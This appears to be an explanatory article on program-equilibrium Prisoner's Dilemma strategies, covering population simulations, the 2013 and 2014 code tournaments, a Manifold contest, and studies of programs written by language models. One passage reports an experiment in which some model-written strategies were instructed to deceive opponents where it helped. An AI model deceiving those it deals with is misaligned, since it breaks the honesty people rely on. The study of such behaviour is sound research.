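| DUPOC and TitForTatBot | 30 |
| DUPOC | 8 |
| CooperateBot and DUPOC | 7 |

CooperateBot survives because DUPOC and TitForTatBot defect against DefectBot, which keeps DefectBot's average payoff below 2. A population of only CooperateBots lacks this protection, and DefectBot, DBot and EBot can all invade it.

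Universal defection is an equilibrium, but none of these populations ended there. DUPOC and DefectBot both earn 0 against DefectBot, but DUPOC earns 2 against its own copies, so it can spread among DefectBots from any starting share. In Garrabrant's model, FairBots need a starting share above ε to spread, because reasoning lowers their payoff even when they meet a DefectBot.

Because reading code does not lower a program's payoff, these populations also settle down instead of cycling. Once the exploiters are gone, CooperateBot earns as much as DUPOC and TitForTatBot, so its share stops changing. If proof search reduced DUPOC's payoff by ε, CooperateBot would earn 2 and DUPOC 2 − ε, so no mixture of the two could stay constant. CooperateBots would spread until they made up about two thirds of the population, at which point DefectBot would begin to profit.

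Garrabrant's populations also contain PrudentBot, which exploits CooperateBot while cooperating with FairBot and itself. None of the eight programs both exploits CooperateBot and achieves mutual cooperation with DUPOC. DefectBot, DBot and EBot exploit CooperateBot, but DUPOC defects against all three. Duclaux and colleagues also worked out how a PrudentBot with a limit on proof length would behave, although they left it out of the population study. Under their main assumption about proof lengths, this PrudentBot and DUPOC defect against each other, so it would earn no more than DefectBot in any of the fully cooperative mixtures.

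### Other sets of programs, and the other assumption

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the simulations with different sets of programs. When they removed CUPOD, all populations still reached full cooperation. When they added CupodTrollBot and its counterpart DupocTrollBot, which defects only against DUPOC, 97.5% of populations did. DupocTrollBot helps DefectBot and hurts DUPOC, because DefectBot earns 3 against it and DUPOC earns 0.

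DefectBots also exploit DupocTrollBots until the DupocTrollBots die out, but DUPOC may be extremely rare by then. DUPOC earns a positive payoff only when it meets its own copies, so its share u grows at a rate of about 2u². It would take about 500 million units of time to grow from a share of one in a billion to a sizeable one. The longest simulations ran for a billion units, and 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulations ended.

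With two more programs, CIMCIC and DIMDID, all populations reached full cooperation again. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. It makes the same moves as DUPOC against the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with it. CIMCIC survived alongside DUPOC in every population.

The results for the original eight also depend on the unproved assumption that DUPOC defects against DBot and EBot. If it cooperates with both instead, 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation, and the remaining 41 are still at full defection when the simulations end. Two more partly cooperative equilibria appear under this alternative assumption, but no population reaches either.

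EBot then behaves much like PrudentBot. It defects against CooperateBot and cooperates with DUPOC and its own copies. Duclaux and colleagues describe the fully cooperative group of equilibria as unchanged, but their payoffs rule out some of its mixtures. Against 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DUPOC, for example, EBot would earn 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 8/3, which is more than 2. CooperateBot can still appear if its share is at most three times TitForTatBot's, because EBot cooperates with TitForTatBot and earns −1, which keeps EBot's average payoff from exceeding 2.

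## Constant programs in tournaments and in programs written by language models

In the population studies, the researchers picked the programs and knew how each one was supposed to behave. Tournament entrants write programs without knowing which others they will meet, and their programs don't always behave as intended. The constant programs, CooperateBot and DefectBot, have an advantage here because they contain almost nothing that can go wrong.

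### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong for programs written in Scheme, a dialect of Lisp. Each program played every other program once, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and had ten seconds to return an answer. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector. The entrant with the highest total won half a bitcoin.

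*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) describes a tournament with 21 entries. The top three scored 39, 38 and 36 points, and all three ignored the opponent's code and chose their moves at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected 80% of the time, and the other two defected half the time. Three people entered CooperateBot, but nobody entered DefectBot.

A commenter then ran the same 21 programs against each other another 100 times, and the order changed. The last column of the table shows how many of a program's 20 opponents cooperated with it, calculated from its average score and its own rate of defection. This works because in each game a program earns 2 if its opponent cooperates, plus 1 if it defects itself.

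| Entry | What it did | First run | Mean of 100 reruns | Rank in reruns | Opponents that cooperated (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 | 1 | 10 |
| selbram | Defected against everyone | 34 | 36.15 | 2 | 8 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected with probability 0.8 | 39 | 34.95 | 3 | 9.5 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected with probability 0.5 | 36 | 32.48 | 6 | 11 |
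| rpglover64 | Defected with probability 0.5 | 38 | 32.03 | 7 | 11 |
| Three CooperateBots | Cooperated with everyone | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each | 16 to 18 | 13 |

Luck had a large effect on scores in the first run. The three CooperateBots had identical code but scored 24, 26 and 28, because the random programs happened to treat them differently. Over the reruns, their averages were within 0.06 of each other. Scores vary even more for programs that randomize their own moves. If a program defects at random half the time, its number of defections in 20 games has a standard deviation of about 2.2, before counting any luck in what its opponents do. All three medallists scored between 3.5 and 6 points above their later averages. A single run with one prize favours programs that randomize, because only one of them has to be lucky for such a program to finish first.

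### Why so few programs took advantage of blind opponents

Although CooperateBot is easy to exploit, 13 of its 20 opponents cooperated with it. Some were designed to do so. An entrant called nshepperd started with a version of PrudentBot that would have exploited the CooperateBots, but removed its second test for fear that other programs would punish the exploitation. After seeing the results, nshepperd thought this had probably been a mistake. Another entrant said that he and others had expected complex programs to outnumber simple ones, and that some of their tricks against the complex ones made it harder to exploit the simple ones.

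Running a random program doesn't reveal what it will do in the real game. A program that copies the result of one simulation cooperates with Sy's entry a fifth of the time, although defecting would always earn more. An author could have dealt with this by running the opponent several times or searching its code for the instruction that generates random numbers. Several participants said they would have added a test for randomness if they had expected so many random entries.

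Other programs tried to analyse their opponents and failed. The entry by nshepperd simulated its opponent in an environment that handled one standard Scheme command incorrectly, so it crashed whenever the opponent used that command to run code. HonoreDB cut down an entry at the last minute because of bugs, and the version that played had no timer to stop a slow simulation. The program that came last searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine" and "eval". Another entry cooperated with DefectBot and defected against its own copy, which its author noticed but didn't bother to change. Three entries averaged less than the CooperateBots.

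Before the deadline, one of the people who entered CooperateBot wrote Python versions of the strategies that others were discussing and ran his own tournament. Many of them checked whether an opponent cooperated with CooperateBot, and CooperateBot did quite well. He also wanted a baseline for judging the other entries, and he didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything more complicated in the time he had.

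### The two entries that did best in the reruns

Selbram wrote a conditional program that simulated its opponent and copied the result, but first checked whether the opponent could handle a program that reproduced its own code. The check was supposed to make it defect against CooperateBots, random programs and anything else that didn't simulate its opponent in a meaningful way. Selbram expected to meet many more programs that copied their opponents, and to cooperate with them. In the first run no opponent triggered cooperation, so the program always defected, as a DefectBot would. Another participant found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with Selbram's program would always have cooperated with a real DefectBot. The results of Selbram's program are therefore a fair estimate of how DefectBot would have done.

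Quinn's entry also defected against almost everyone, but it cooperated with the CooperateBots to trick programs that used CooperateBot as a probe. It gave up 3 points by doing this, one for each CooperateBot it could have exploited. But about two more opponents cooperated with it than with selbram's entry, and this gained it about 4 points. The difference accounts for its 0.93-point lead.

Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the ten-second limit and get 0 instead of 1. The delay did not raise Quinn's own score but lowered competitors' scores, which is useful only when the aim is to finish first.

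Glass (2026) writes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that attempts to analyse code in this tournament failed so thoroughly that the top three programs ignored it. That is true of the first run, but the reruns give less support to ignoring code. In the reruns, the best program that ignored code came third, and the best program overall used it, though only to recognise three very simple opponents.

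Judging by the table, what mattered was how often a program defected. Among the entries that treated every opponent alike, including selbram's, the average scores were 36 for the one that always defected, 35 for the one that defected 80% of the time, about 32 for those that tossed a fair coin, and 26 for those that never defected. CooperateBot gave up 20 points by never defecting, and it needed ten more cooperating opponents than selbram's entry to make up for it, but had only five more. A field with more working FairBots would have reversed this order, so the tournament is evidence about the programs these 21 people wrote, not about which programs can form an equilibrium.

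### Later contests

A successor tournament in 2014 let programs run their opponents' code but not read it. Each match lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the lower-scoring half of the field dropped out after each stage. The eleven entries included one DefectBot and no CooperateBot. In 1,000 repetitions, DefectBot never got past the first stage. Against tit for tat, it earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, or 104 in total, while two programs that cooperate with each other in every round earn 300 each.

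The two programs that tied for first place used simulation to check whether their opponent would punish a defection, and defected if it wouldn't. They would therefore have exploited a CooperateBot too. But complexity didn't guarantee success, since an entry with almost 500 lines of code was eliminated in the first stage every time, along with DefectBot.

*Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* was a contest for JavaScript programs held on Manifold, a prediction-market website. People submitted 62 programs, of which 42 passed the checks for errors and forbidden tricks. Each of the 42 played a match against every program, including itself. A match lasted between 1 and 100 games. A program earned its average payoff per game in each match, and its score was the total over its 42 matches. Programs could read and run their opponent's code and see the earlier moves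 of the match.

| Program | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (simulates its opponent) | 85.5 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 66.2 | 10 |
| Average of all 42 | 59.5 | |
| DefectBot | 57.0 | 26 |
| CooperateBot | 42.3 | 42 |

Only the winner scored more than 84, which is what each program would have scored if everyone had cooperated. It predicted what its opponent would do next, and what the opponent would do after one and two defections. If the opponent would cooperate now but defect after being defected against, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. The winner tested whether an opponent would still cooperate with a defector by adding an imaginary defection to the history it showed the simulated opponent.

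This time, the random program ranked above only two CooperateBots when the winner's author averaged 100 repetitions of the contest, and a group of DefectBots ranked above it. Longer matches reduce the role of luck and give programs that look at past moves time to stop cooperating.

The scores also show how far CooperateBot was from overtaking DefectBot. With these payoffs, CooperateBot comes out ahead only if the share of games in which opponents cooperate with it is more than 50 percentage points higher than the share for DefectBot, just as FairBots had to make up more than half of a population. Opponents cooperated with CooperateBot in about 50% of games and with DefectBot in about 18%, a difference of 32 points. In 2013, the difference between CooperateBot and selbram's entry was 25 points.

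Some of CooperateBot's points came from opponents that checked its code crudely. One entry cooperated with any program containing "r = 1", the JavaScript instruction for cooperating in this contest. CooperateBot consists only of that instruction, so it passed the check, but so would "r = 1; r = 0", which defects. Filan, who took part, said many entrants used checks like this. He agreed that they don't quite make sense on reflection, but thought they were better than nothing when programs had to be so short and fast.

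### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well LLMs understand programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and what programs they write. In the first test, a model read the code of 239 existing strategies and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row against a program that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models made more mistakes about programs that used randomness.

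This test measures something close to, but not the same as, the ability to recognise constant programs. It uses CooperateBot as a probe, and both CooperateBot and tit for tat cooperate with the probe for ten rounds. A model could therefore get both right without distinguishing tit for tat, which would react to a defection, from CooperateBot, which would not.

In the second experiment, two players, both using the model Kimi-K2, wrote programs to play ten-round matches against each other. They revised their programs nine times and could read the opponent's previous version each time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much each program used the code it received, but did not count the constant programs. The first versions used the received code most. Later versions relied mainly on the moves played so far, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma many were variants of tit for tat.

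Such a program ignores its opponent's code but isn't constant, because it still reacts to the opponent's moves. In a single game, with no earlier moves to react to, it would take the same action against everyone. Most of the reacting was done by the model that wrote the program, when it revised its strategy. A second model, acting as judge, classified only 9.9% of the revised strategies as unrelated to what the opponent had submitted before.

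In a smaller experiment, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code is similar to their own. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both players had cooperated in the previous round. Two CooperateBots would have scored 100% on both measures, so these results don't show that the programs' cooperation was conditional.

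The evolutionary test compared instructions to the model, not types of program. One group was told to maximise its score, another to do so cooperatively and without deception, and a third to deceive where it helped. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive group. In a second game, where players collect coloured coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over. The cooperative group's success is weak evidence about CooperateBot, because its players were allowed to defend themselves and most of their programs included countermeasures against the opponent.

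### Strategies in plain English

Glass's own study includes both constant strategies, but replaces programs with short written descriptions. One player, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally or takes them all. An LLM reads both players' descriptions and decides whether the dictator's description implies sharing or taking. The two constant strategies are Generous, which always shares, and Selfish, which always takes. Each of the nine strategies in the study played against every strategy, including itself, in both roles.

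The two constant strategies, Generous and Selfish, came eighth and ninth, with scores of 48.1 and 40.4. The best strategy, Mirror, which shares with those who would share with it, scored 59.1. Both constant strategies were weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy did at least as well against each of the nine and better against at least one. Mirror, for example, weakly dominated Generous. Glass notes that this result holds only for these nine strategies, since an opponent like ExceptBot could single out any of them.

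Always sharing beat always taking here, although CooperateBot had done worse than DefectBot in the Manifold contest. The payoffs explain much of this. Glass values v units at ln(1 + v), so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Receiving a share is worth ln 31, or about 3.43, while taking everything instead of sharing gains the dictator ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68. A share is therefore worth about five times as much to the recipient as the dictator loses by giving it, compared with twice as much in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far. This meant that Generous would outscore Selfish if the percentage of strategies that shared with it was more than about 20 points higher than the percentage that shared with Selfish. The actual difference was 44 points, since five of the nine strategies shared with Generous and only one, Generous itself, shared with Selfish.

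The models easily recognised the two constant strategies, Generous and Selfish. Glass had three models judge all 81 pairings, and they disagreed about five, none of which involved either strategy. But this was an easy test, because both descriptions are explicit about what the strategy does.

Two of the other strategies treat Generous in opposite ways. Cooperation Coalition takes from it because unconditional sharing supports takers like Selfish. Chivalry treats each opponent as that opponent would treat Generous, so it takes from anyone who exploits unconditional sharers. Glass also modelled a population in which strategies became more common the more they earned. Under strong selection, the population ended up in one of two states, and Selfish almost disappeared in both. From about 80% of starting points, Cooperation Coalition shared the population with Mirror and another conditional strategy,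 and Generous almost disappeared. From the other 20%, Chivalry and Generous both survived, with Generous making up about 17% of the population.

The second state is stable only if a share is worth more than four times what the giver loses by giving it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that ratio is two, so Chivalry can't keep Cooperation Coalition out, and Generous loses Chivalry's protection.
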